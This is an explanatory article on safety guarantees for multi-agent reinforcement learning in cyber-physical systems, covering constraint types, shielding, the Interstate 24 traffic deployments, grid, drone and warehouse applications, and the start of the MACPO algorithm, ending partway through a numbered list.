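# Safety guarantees for multi-agent reinforcement learning in cyber-physical systems

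## What a safety guarantee says about learning agents in a physical system

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment, such as an inverter that feeds solar power into the grid, a car with automated braking, or a drone. Many such systems contain several controllers that act on the same surroundings. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes smart grids, search and rescue teams, package delivery and space systems among its examples. Control engineers traditionally design a controller from a mathematical model of the equipment, but in reinforcement learning the controller improves by trial and error. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several controllers do so in a shared environment.

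A safety guarantee for such controllers is a conditional statement that a specified property holds over a specified period if certain premises hold. Two guarantees that are both called "provable safety" can differ in the property, the period and the premises.

### Agents, policies and joint actions

In this setting, an agent is the software that controls one machine. It repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, usually with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

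The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.

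A Markov game extends the model to $n$ agents. The transition function now takes the joint action, the combination $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ of all agents' actions at one moment. If the agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid s).$$

This formula matters for safety. Suppose two cars wait at a junction and, in the same state, each sometimes enters. The probability that both enter is the product of their individual probabilities, which is above zero. Independent random choices therefore cannot allow either car to enter while ensuring that the two never enter together.

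Few real controllers have access to the full state. A car's sensors cannot detect what is around a corner, and an inverter measures voltage only at its own connection. The usual response is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents learn with shared information, often in a simulator, but act on local observations once deployed. Studies differ on whether deployed agents may also send each other messages, and on the terms they use. Garg and colleagues call a system "decentralised" if its agents do not communicate and "distributed" if they do, and they note that the literature has no consensus on either term.

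### Why safe actions can be unsafe together

The junction is an example of a general difficulty, which *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) reduces to two agents with two actions each. If 0 means "wait" and 1 means "enter", the joint actions (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, and (1,1) is unsafe.

Each car could instead have its own rule. A cautious rule permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other car does. This forbids both cars from entering, so both wait forever, even though the efficient outcome (1,0) is safe. A lenient rule permits an action if it is safe for at least one action of the other car. This allows both cars to enter, so they can crash. Separate rules are sound only if every combination of actions they permit is in the safe set. At this junction, that requires forbidding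 at least one car from ever entering.

Adalat and colleagues recover the lost outcome by obliging car 2 always to wait and allowing car 1 to rely on this. A traffic light is a richer version, since it ties each driver's obligation to a signal that both can see. The safety of car 1's action then depends on what car 2 does, so inspecting car 1 alone cannot establish that the action is safe.

Garg and colleagues separate local safety properties, such as a speed limit or the distance to a fixed obstacle, from global ones, such as the distance between two robots or the connectedness of their communication network. Each agent can check a local property by itself, but it may be impossible to split a global property into rules for individual agents. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves that a separate shield for each agent (a component that blocks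 unsafe actions) can keep the whole system safe, but notes that such local shields often do not exist.

### Property, period, strength and premises

A safety property is usually defined as a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that each robot reaches its goal. Two robots that never move satisfy any rule against collisions, so a safety guarantee alone is no evidence that a system is useful. A safety property must also specify what it covers, such as one pair of robots or the whole fleet. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so if each pair has at most a 1% chance of colliding, the general bound on the chance of any collision in the fleet is 45%.

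The period a safety guarantee covers matters because a learning agent makes its worst mistakes early. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists whether each algorithm has a proof of safety during training, after convergence (once learning has settled), or not at all. Among the algorithms in its table that learn by direct interaction under a limit on expected cumulative cost, only one has a guarantee that covers training. Almost all those that limit the cost of every step with certainty have such a guarantee. An agent that learns from recorded data or in a simulator is trivially safe during training because it operates no physical equipment, but this does not protect anyone after deployment.

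"Safe during training" has more than one meaning. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) studies a single robot and bounds how far each successive policy can exceed its safety limit. The bound applies to each policy, not to the total number of collisions during training. If the limit allows a collision in 1% of episodes and training takes 100,000 episodes, there could be around 1,000 collisions even if every policy met the limit. The guarantee also weakens with more updates, since the bound holds over $K$ updates with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure per update. Guarantees for deployment can also be limited in time. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) gives a guarantee of safe operation only up to a chosen time horizon.

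In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels of safety guarantee: the system always respects the constraint, respects it with a stated probability, or only has an incentive to respect it. They place limits on expected cost in the weakest level. The choice of level depends on how serious a single violation would be. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a robot arm may suffer permanent damage if it exceeds its torque limit once, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) gives vehicle collisions and grid voltage limits as cases for the strictest level. According to that review, the strictest level requires an accurate model and a tolerance for cautious behaviour.

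All of this rests on the premises. Safety guarantees, Brunke and colleagues write, "can only be derived from the assumptions and structure captured by the problem formalization". The premises can be demanding. The result of Mestres and colleagues requires a minimum number $N$ of trial episodes before each update, and one of its two conditions is

$$N \ge \frac{2 d \tilde B^2 \log(4d/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

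where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy, $\tilde B$ bounds the size of the gradient estimates and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated sampling error. Take a modest network with 100,000 parameters, set $\tilde B$ to 1 and both $\epsilon$ and $\bar\delta$ to 0.01, and the formula asks for about 35 billion episodes per update. It is no surprise that Mestres and colleagues report that their experiments do not meet this condition. They add that the robots were safer in practice than the bound implies. That is encouraging evidence about the robots, but the theorem did not supply it.

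### Four forms of guarantee for two approaching robots

Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor, each keeping to a lane on its own side. Each robot chooses an action 50 times a second for ten seconds, for a total of 500 steps. Step $t$ is a collision step, $U_t = 1$, if the gap between the robots is below half a metre, and $U_t = 0$ otherwise.

| Form | Example for the two robots | In symbols |
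|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | The average number of collision steps per run is at most 0.01 | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t U_t\right] \le 0.01$ |
| Limit on probability | The chance that a run contains any collision step is at most 1% | $\Pr(U_t = 1 \text{ for some } t) \le 0.01$ |
| No collision ever | No run that can occur contains a collision step | $U_t = 0$ for all $t$, in every possible run |
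| Return to a stable state | After a small push, each robot comes back to its lane | lane offset $\to 0$ as $t \to \infty$ |

"No collision ever" implies both limits above it, with zero in place of 0.01. The relation between those two limits is less obvious. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never larger than the sum of their chances, so

$$\Pr(U_t = 1 \text{ for some } t) \le \sum_t \Pr(U_t = 1) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t U_t\Big].$$

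Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that limiting the expected number of violations is a conservative substitute for limiting the probability of any violation. For example, if the average number of collision steps is 0.01, the probability of a collision is at most 1%.

Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the cost limit. Suppose the robots collide in 1% of runs but stay wedged together for 100 steps each time. They meet the probability limit, but they average one collision step per run, which is 100 times the cost limit. Garg and colleagues write the sum and the probability as equal, which is correct only if a run can contain at most one collision step, for instance because it ends at the first.

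Discounting weakens the implication, and many learning algorithms discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at the last of the 500 steps counts as 0.0066 of a collision. Mestres and colleagues work out the damage. They set the threshold on the discounted sum so that it would imply a collision probability of at most $\delta$ if $\gamma$ were 1. For smaller $\gamma$ the implied limit rises to $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, with

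$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^{-k},$$

where $T+1$ is the number of steps. For the two robots $\kappa$ comes to about 30, and a target of 1% turns into a guarantee of 30%. This is not just slack in the proof: a pair of policies that collides only at the final step, in 29% of runs, really does satisfy the discounted limit. Dividing the per-step allowance by $\kappa$ repairs the implication, at the price of a stricter constraint.

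A safety constraint can limit the amount of damage rather than the number of collisions, but a limit on average damage still allows wide variation between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem in which every move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, until the agent goes right. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It follows that one run in six does no damage and about 13% of runs do more than ten units. If the limit of 5 must instead hold with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every run.

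Limits on expected cost and limits on the probability of any cost are equivalent at one threshold, zero. If the cost is never negative and its expected total must be zero, discounted or not, then the probability of any cost must also be zero. This constraint is difficult for the learning algorithm to meet, because it must reach exactly zero and usually only gets close.

Probability limits are easy to misread because they can apply to each time step or to a whole run. Brunke and colleagues apply the probability to each step, while the limit in the table covers the whole run. If the robots had a 1% chance of violation at each step, and the steps were independent, 99.3% of their runs would contain a violation, compared with at most 1% under a per-run limit of 1%.

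Stability differs from the other three. It generally means that the state stays bounded, and in its stronger form that the system converges to a desired state. Two robots may bump into each other and then return smoothly to their lanes, which satisfies the stability guarantee but breaks the rule against collisions. If they instead stop for good in the middle of the corridor, they avoid a collision but fail the stability guarantee. Engineers can connect stability to safety if they can find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and never rises as the system moves. A system that starts below some level of this quantity stays below it. If every state below that level is free of collisions, the proof of stability also proves safety for those starting states.

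### What several agents add

All four forms apply to a single robot among fixed obstacles. A second learning robot changes the problem, first of all because the obstacle now learns too. From the point of view of robot A, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after its own action $a^A$ is

$$P^A(s' \mid s, a^A) = \sum_{a^B} \pi^B(a^B \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^A, a^B),$$

and this changes whenever robot B updates its policy $\pi^B$. Suppose that A has learned to pass on the left because B always kept to the other side. If B then tries something new, A's unchanged action can cause a crash, and A's earlier experience is evidence about a teammate that no longer exists. Fixing all policies at deployment removes this source of trouble, unless some machines go on learning or an operator replaces one of them.

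Having only local information further limits which actions a robot can safely take. If two situations look identical to a robot, its policy must treat them identically, so it can use only actions that are safe in both. Centralised training does not remove this restriction because, even if the training computer has the position of every robot, the guarantee has to hold for policies that run without that information.

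Verification also gets harder as the fleet grows. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions, ten have almost ten million and twenty have about 95 trillion. Garg and colleagues conclude that formally verifying the whole fleet as one system is generally intractable. Checking the robots in pairs takes far less computation, but it doesn't prove that the whole fleet is safe, because a robot that swerves to avoid the one on its left may drive into the one on its right.

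Finally, what a robot can guarantee depends on what it assumes about other agents' behaviour. Garg and colleagues describe methods that assume neighbours will cooperate, methods that assume they will hold their speed, and methods that prepare for a neighbour that actively pursues the robot. Suppose both robots in the corridor travel at 1 metre per second and brake at 1 metre per second squared, so that each needs half a metre to stop. If both brake, one metre beyond the safety margin is enough. If only one brakes, no initial distance is enough, because the other eventually reaches it. Stopping is therefore not a safe action against such a neighbour, and the robot needs room to retreat or turn aside. Sharing the avoidance equally lets both robots brake later and waste less of the corridor, but neither is safe unless the other does its half.

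## Uses in power grids, traffic, vehicles and robot teams

In November 2022, 100 cars with experimental cruise control joined the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities working with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, tested whether a small number of controlled cars could reduce stop-and-go waves. These waves start when one driver brakes slightly and each driver behind brakes a little harder, until cars further back stop. A car that keeps a larger gap and a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave and save fuel for the drivers behind it.

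*Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, written by the test's organisers, describes the test as the largest mobile traffic control experiment to date. The test ran many learned controllers on one public road, but the controllers had not been trained jointly.

### The 100-car test

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes training the policy in a simulator with a single-agent method. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) details an earlier version. A simulated lead car replays a speed recording from the real highway, one learning car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the learning car for 50 seconds at a time. On the highway, each car ran its own copy of the finished network. U.S. Department of Energy slides on the project list multi-agent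 methods among those being tested during development, but the fleet's learned controller came from single-agent training.

According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central server sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network, and a controller in the car combined that speed with data from the car's factory sensors. The cars did not communicate with each other. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* mentions only Nissan Rogues in the fleet, while INFORMS (2023), a society for operations research, also lists Toyota and Cadillac models. Jang and colleagues ran the learned controller on the Nissans, and a different controller ran on the Toyotas.

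The learned network never touched the brakes or the accelerator. It changed the settings of the factory adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down to keep its distance from the car in front. A simple rule limited the speed setting. If $a$ is the speed that the network asks for and $\bar v$ is the car's average speed over the last second, both in miles per hour (mph), the command was

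$$s = \min\big(\max\big(\min(\max(a,\ \bar v - 15),\ \bar v + 5),\ 20\big),\ 73\big).$$

At 50 mph, a request for 70 therefore became 55. Jang and colleagues added the inner limits after drivers commented on the ride, and chose the outer limits of 20 and 73 mph to keep the commands in a safe region. The rule does not use the distance to the car ahead, so it cannot prevent a collision. In a stationary queue it sets the cruise control to 20 mph, and only the factory cruise control and the driver keep the car from hitting the one in front.

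An earlier version of the controller, which commanded acceleration directly, did have a distance rule in simulation. It braked at 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap fell below

$$h_{\min} = 6\left[\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right],$$

where $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the two cars' speeds in metres per second. With both cars at 30 metres per second, the threshold is 30 metres. Suppose that the leader then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. It stops in 56 metres and the follower in 150, so the follower would have needed a gap of 94 metres. Jang and colleagues rightly call the rule a soft constraint. It encourages safe distances but guarantees nothing against a leader that brakes harder than the follower.

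Most of the faults during the week occurred in the software around the policy. On Monday the planner supplied only default values, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was stopped. On Wednesday some cars going east were recorded as going west, the direction in which the controller was supposed to run, and the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server answered slowly or not at all. By Friday the team had fixed these problems, and all 100 cars ran the learned controller. A theorem about the policy would not have covered these faults unless its premises included correct position data and a working server.

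The team measured the effect on traffic with 276 roadside cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway. Traffic varies too much between days to compare mornings with and without the controlled cars, so Jang and colleagues compared vehicles by their distance from the nearest controlled car ahead. Vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and used less fuel. In Friday's slower traffic, a measure of the combined spread of speed and acceleration was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

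This is suggestive evidence of smoother traffic. But vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly, and fuel use was measured over time rather than per mile, so lower speed alone could account for part of the saving. The project's figure of 9% better fuel economy comes from a simulation in which 4% of the cars were controlled. None of these measures is a rate of collisions or near misses. The test was also short, because apart from a few test cars, the fleet used its ordinary cruise control on Monday and stayed off the road on Tuesday due to the weather. The test therefore provides little evidence about safety beyond the fact that the fleet could run the learned controller on three mornings, on top of factory cruise control and with trained drivers at the wheel.

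### Jointly trained speed limits on the same highway

In a later system on the same highway, the agents did learn jointly. They are 67 electronic speed limit signs along 17 miles of road. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, report that the system took control on 8 March 2024, the first field deployment of its kind. It made about 34 million decisions in its first six months, and it was still running when they wrote in 2025, in routine operation rather than as a trial.

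Every 30 seconds, each sign chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It observes traffic speed and density from its own radar sensor and the one assigned to the next sign upstream, and it receives the choice of the next sign downstream. Zhang and colleagues trained eight such agents together in a traffic simulator, with a shared policy and only 5% of simulated drivers obeying the signs. They tested the policy on 34 simulated signs, and then on live data for about a month at a time without letting it set the real speed limits.

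One safety rule concerns the joint action. US guidance on road signs allows the limit to fall by at most 10 mph between successive signs as drivers approach a slowdown. The reward encourages this, but a reward cannot guarantee it. The software therefore removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If $a^{i-1}$ is the limit at the next sign downstream, sign $i$ may choose only limits that satisfy

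$$a^i \le a^{i-1} + 10.$$

The signs choose in order, starting from the furthest downstream, so each already has the value it must respect. A choice of 30 always satisfies the rule, so no sign ever runs out of permitted actions. For this rule, the fixed order and one message solve the problem of the two cars at the junction, because each sign can check on its own a condition that applies to pairs of signs. The guarantee covers any number of signs and needs no model of traffic, but it depends on the order being kept and the messages arriving.

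Three further corrections then bring the posted limit closer to the actual speed of traffic, enforce a lower maximum on certain stretches, and remove a single high limit between two lower ones. A later correction can undo an earlier one. For example, if two successive signs are both set to 70 mph and the second has a maximum of 55, enforcing that maximum creates a 15 mph drop after the check for such drops has already run. The guidance may not apply to a permanent change of limit, but the example shows why the final joint output needs its own check. On Interstate 24, software at the traffic management centre makes that check before posting the limits.

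Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's choices go through without intervention "up to 98%" of the time, excluding signs with lower maximum limits. Over all signs, the figure is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Intervention was also more common in heavy traffic. In the eastbound peak hour, 86.5% of choices went through without intervention, even excluding the signs with lower maximums. Because the software removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, these figures do not measure how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule on its own.

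The learned policy gave better warnings than the rule-based algorithm it replaced. The highway's cameras, which record individual vehicles, show that on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 the policy displayed 30 mph before 88.6% of the stretches where traffic was slower than that. The older algorithm, run on the same radar data without controlling the signs, would have done so for 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare for both. Measured with the radar data that feeds the controller, the policy's success rate was 98%, which leaves out more than four-fifths of the missed warnings. Any simulation study that judges a controller by the simplified data it acts on risks the same error.

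The crash figures are much weaker evidence for the learned policy. Zhang and colleagues compare the year before the variable speed limits began in June 2023 with the year after. Where the system showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one, crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Elsewhere they rose from 23.6 to 26.5. The 26% reduction in the paper's summary appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. Total crashes rose slightly, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier incident, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. But the rule-based algorithm controlled the signs for more than two-thirds of the second year, so the data cannot show how much of any improvement is due to learning.

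### Traffic signals

At a junction with traffic lights, the agent is usually the signal controller. It observes queues and waiting times through cameras or road sensors, and every five to ten seconds it decides whether to keep the current green phase or move to another. Neighbouring junctions affect each other because the traffic that one releases arrives at the next. If a queue grows long enough to block the junction behind it, traffic can stop across a whole district.

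The most dangerous event is much simpler: green lights for two streams of traffic that cross. Engineers do not leave this to the learned policy. They list the compatible phases in advance, and the agent can only pick from the list. The conventional controller also sets the minimum green time and the amber period. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs an amber of about

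$$1 + \frac{13.9}{2 \times 3} = 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

to be able either to stop or to reach the stop line before red. A learning agent has no reason to experiment with this number. Underneath, a separate monitor watches the lamps themselves and switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting greens appear.

Each junction can prevent conflicting green lights on its own, which makes this a local safety property in Garg and colleagues' terms. Coordination between junctions affects delay and blocked roads. A system can therefore guarantee that conflicting green lights never occur, even if its learned controller makes serious mistakes in managing congestion.

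### Inverters, microgrids and buildings

In *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, Jin (2025) surveys uses from frequency regulation to managing electricity demand and notes differences in their safety requirements, the largest of which is the time available.

Rooftop solar panels can raise the voltage on a local power line when they produce more than nearby homes use. Each agent is either an inverter, which connects panels to the grid, or a controller that manages a group of inverters. An inverter typically observes its own voltage and power output and adjusts its reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering any energy on average. This raises or lowers the voltage for the inverter and its neighbours. In studies of learned voltage control, agents often update the reactive power setting every few minutes, while the inverter's built-in electronics regulate the current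 thousands of times a second.

The amount of help an inverter can give depends on how much power it is already delivering. Active power $p$ and reactive power $q$ must satisfy

$$p^2 + q^2 \le s_{\max}^2,$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the rating of the inverter. A 10 kVA inverter that delivers 8 kW can still provide 6 kvar of reactive power, but at 10 kW it can provide none. On a sunny day, the inverters may thus have least room to correct the voltage when it is highest. No policy can keep the voltage within its limits if the available equipment cannot do so, and any guarantee needs a premise that a feasible action exists.

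Voltage standards also allow some time outside the limits. The European standard EN 50160 requires 95% of the ten-minute averages in a week to lie within 10% of the nominal voltage, so about 50 of the 1,008 averages, or more than eight hours, may lie outside this band. Fixed voltage curves in the inverters, adjustable transformers and switched capacitors handle ordinary variation. Larger deviations can damage equipment, so each inverter has a protective trip that disconnects it. The trip protects a single machine, but if many inverters disconnect at once in response to the same disturbance, the grid suddenly loses their power, so conventional protection can also create a joint safety problem.

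A microgrid is a small network that can run separately from the main grid. Here the agents may be generators, batteries and large loads, which observe frequency, voltage and battery charge and adjust their power. When supply falls short of demand by $\Delta P$, the frequency initially changes at a rate of

$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right| = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2 H S},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $S$ is the rated power of the generators, and the inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotating parts could supply that power. With a shortfall of 10% on a 50 Hz system, an inertia constant of 5 seconds gives two seconds before the frequency has dropped by 1 Hz. An inertia constant of 1 second leaves 0.4 seconds. A learned policy that updates every few seconds is too slow to help. Fast local controllers, which change their power in proportion to the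 frequency error, must stabilise the network first, and stability proofs for learned controllers at this level need a model of how the devices interact. Battery management systems and circuit breakers provide the last protection.

Buildings tolerate control errors much better. The agents control heating and cooling in separate rooms, or each manage one building in a district. They observe temperature, occupancy, weather and the price of electricity, and change temperature settings every few minutes to an hour. If a building would take about 20 hours to lose most of its heat and it is 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, it initially cools by about one degree an hour. Discomfort on one afternoon can be averaged over a month. The joint danger is that buildings served by the same power line can overload it if they all respond to a low price by heating at the same time. Thermostats, limits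 on how often a compressor can restart and electrical protection remain in place below the learned policy.

### Connected vehicles, drones and warehouse robots

In a platoon of connected cars or trucks, each vehicle measures its distance from the one ahead by radar and may receive that vehicle's speed and braking commands by radio. It adjusts its acceleration about ten times a second. Communication lets a follower brake sooner, so it can safely drive closer to the vehicle ahead. If two vehicles travel at 30 metres per second and can brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 3 metres when the follower starts braking 0.1 seconds after the leader. With a human reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it shrinks by 45 metres. A short gap saves fuel and road space, but it is safe only if messages arrive on time and the vehicles have similar brakes. Automatic emergency braking and the driver remain as backups,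 though the driver cannot help if the gap is too short for a human to react in time.

Each drone in a team observes its own position and those of nearby drones using cameras, radio messages or an external tracking system. The learned policy commands velocity or acceleration, often ten or more times a second, while a conventional flight controller stabilises the aircraft at a higher rate. Unsafe events include collisions, leaving the permitted area and running out of battery in the air. If two drones fly towards each other at 10 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, each needs 10 metres to stop. If they detect each other when 50 metres apart, they have 1.5 seconds before both must start braking. Wind and the downward airflow from a drone above make the simplest equations of motion less accurate, so the safety margin must also cover the resulting errors.

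The usual protections for a drone are a virtual boundary and a command to hover, return or land after a fault. These rules are safe for one aircraft under suitable conditions. They are not enough for a team, because if a radio failure sends every drone home by the shortest route, their paths may cross when they can no longer coordinate.

A warehouse robot typically carries shelves or parcels between squares on a marked floor. It observes its position, its destination and some of the nearby traffic, and chooses its next move about once a second. Two robots must not enter the same square or swap places. Operators have long run large fleets with conventional planning software that reserves squares in advance. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops in 1.1 metres. In many warehouses, fences or access rules keep people out of the robots' way,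 and scanners and emergency stops protect people who do enter.

Stopping is usually a good backup action for a warehouse robot because it uses little energy and leaves the robot in a stable position. On a highway, stopping exposes a car to the traffic behind it, and staying still in the air requires power and control. Even in a warehouse, two robots that stop facing each other in a narrow aisle may wait forever, so the planner has to prevent deadlock as well as collisions.

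### How much of the evidence comes from real systems

Most research on learned control of these systems stops at simulation. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe ten earlier studies of learned speed-limit controllers, six of which used multi-agent methods, and state that none had been used on a real highway. The remaining challenges Jin lists include scaling safe learning to large power systems, handling uncertainty and integrating with existing infrastructure.

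*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment with small vehicles in a model city. The researchers transferred a policy from a simulator without further training. Adding random noise to its observations and actions during training cut travel time at a roundabout by 5% compared with a policy trained without noise. In a later experiment, training against deliberately chosen disturbances worked better than random noise. Such tests include real delays and imperfect motors, but the researchers still control the road and everyone on it. Researchers have also flown drone teams in laboratories, and power researchers connect real controllers to a simulated grid.

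Field trials are rare partly because they take a lot of time and people. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the 100-car test required several months of planning, more than 60 researchers and over 150 trained drivers. Most field experiments with reinforcement learning in transport have used automated vehicles, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*. Learned heating controllers have run in individual buildings, and some cities have tried learned traffic signals at a few junctions. These trials rarely test whether a group of agents remains safe together.

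Researchers would still need such tests even with a better simulator, because fitting a simulator to real traffic is itself a research problem. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) compares several fitting methods, including two that researchers had applied to Interstate 24, one of which helped to prepare the 100-car test. Even a well-fitted model describes past driving, and learned controllers may change how people drive.

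### Why the applications need different guarantees

A limit on average cost suits discomfort in buildings, where many good hours can offset one bad one. It would be a poor choice for preventing simultaneous green lights for crossing traffic, which designers can rule out completely by limiting signals to a short list of phases. The speed signs on Interstate 24 can have an absolute guarantee about the limits they display, but only statistical evidence is realistic for crashes, because they depend on drivers.

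Cars and drones need a guarantee against every collision, but their continuous motion and short reaction times make this hard to prove without an accurate model and a reliable backup action. In a power grid, the voltage or frequency may leave its normal range briefly, provided that it returns before equipment disconnects or is damaged. Grids therefore need a stability guarantee and firm limits on the size and duration of the deviation. Warehouse robots have few possible moves and can usually stop, so exhaustive checks are more practical, at least for small groups, but the guarantee must also ensure that the robots keep making progress on their tasks.

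The times in the table are typical values or follow from the examples above, and the last column refers to learned control.

| Application | Unsafe event | Time available to react | Quality of the physical model | Furthest stage of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway speed signs | Abrupt drop in posted limits; missed warning of a queue | 30 seconds per update | Exact for the display rules, weak for drivers | Routine operation, with joint learning |
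| Connected cars | Collision | About a second | Good for the vehicle, weak for other drivers | Field trial, with single-agent learning in the 100-car test |
| Traffic signals | Crossing greens; blocked junctions | Under a second for a lamp fault, minutes for a growing queue | Exact for signal phases, moderate for traffic | Small field trials; mostly simulation |
| Inverters for voltage control | Voltage outside its limits; mass disconnection | Fractions of a second for large deviations, minutes for small ones | Good if the operator knows the lines and loads | Laboratory hardware; mostly simulation |
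| Microgrids | Frequency collapse; battery damage | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | Good for known devices, weaker when they change | Laboratory hardware; mostly simulation |
| Buildings | Discomfort; overloaded supply line | Minutes to hours | Moderate, and different for each building | Field trials of single controllers; groups mostly in simulation |
| Drone teams | Collision; loss of control | About one to two seconds | Good in calm air, weaker in wind or close formation | Laboratory flights |
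| Warehouse robots | Collision; deadlock | One to two seconds | Good on a marked floor | Laboratory robots; mostly simulation |

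## Limits on expected cost

A limit on average discomfort in a building is an example of a limit on expected cost. This is the easiest guarantee to build into a learning algorithm, because expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected total reward. An algorithm that can estimate and increase expected reward can therefore estimate and reduce expected cost, without a model of the equipment. How much safety this provides depends on the threshold, the discount factor and, with several agents, whether they can coordinate their random choices.

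### The constrained Markov game

A constrained Markov game adds costs and thresholds to a Markov game. In the version that Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, introduced for safe MARL, all agents share one reward. Agent $i$ also has one or more cost functions $C^i_j(s, a^i)$, each with a threshold $c^i_j$. A joint policy $\pi$ is feasible if, for every agent $i$ and every cost $j$,

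$$J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\right] \le c^i_j.$$

For a drone, one cost might equal 1 whenever it is too close to another drone, and a second might be the energy it uses.

Each cost depends on the state and the agent's own action, but not on the other agents' actions at that moment. Gu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an action first has a local effect and harms other agents later. If two cars enter a junction together, they therefore incur the cost only at the next step, in the state where they have collided.

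The thresholds apply to individual agents, so the fleet's total expected cost can be much larger. Suppose ten robots each have a threshold of 0.1, and each collision adds a cost of 1 to both robots involved. Their expected costs may add up to 1, which allows the fleet an average of half a collision per run. Discounting weakens the limit further.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision of cost 1 at step 200 counts as $0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$. A limit of 0.1 on expected discounted cost therefore allows such a collision in 0.1/0.134, or about 75%, of episodes. From step 230 onwards, a collision counts as less than 0.1, so the limit allows one in every episode. A robot that acts 50 times a second reaches step 230 after 4.6 seconds.

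The expectation also averages over starting states. If a run begins in one of ten equally likely layouts, the robots could crash immediately every time they start in one particular layout and still meet a threshold of 0.1. Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't assure an operator that a run is safe when the operator can see that the robots are in that layout.

### MACPO: small changes, one agent at a time

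Gu and colleagues' main algorithm, MACPO, is designed to keep every policy feasible during training. It extends constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method based on the idea that data gathered with the old policy can be used to predict the cost of a new one if the two behave almost alike.

The prediction uses advantages, one for reward and one for each cost. An action's advantage is the change in expected total reward or cost if the agent takes that action now and then returns to its current policy. MACPO measures the distance between an old and a new policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as they differ. $D^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state.

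One iteration of the theoretical algorithm goes as follows:

1. Compute the reward and cost advantages of the current joint policy for all states and actions.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let the first agent choose a new policy that raises the predicted reward, minus a penalty for the distance from its old policy. It may choose only among policies whose predicted costs, plus a safety margin, stay within its thresholds.
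4. Let each later agent do the same, using the new policies of the agents before it when it predicts the reward.

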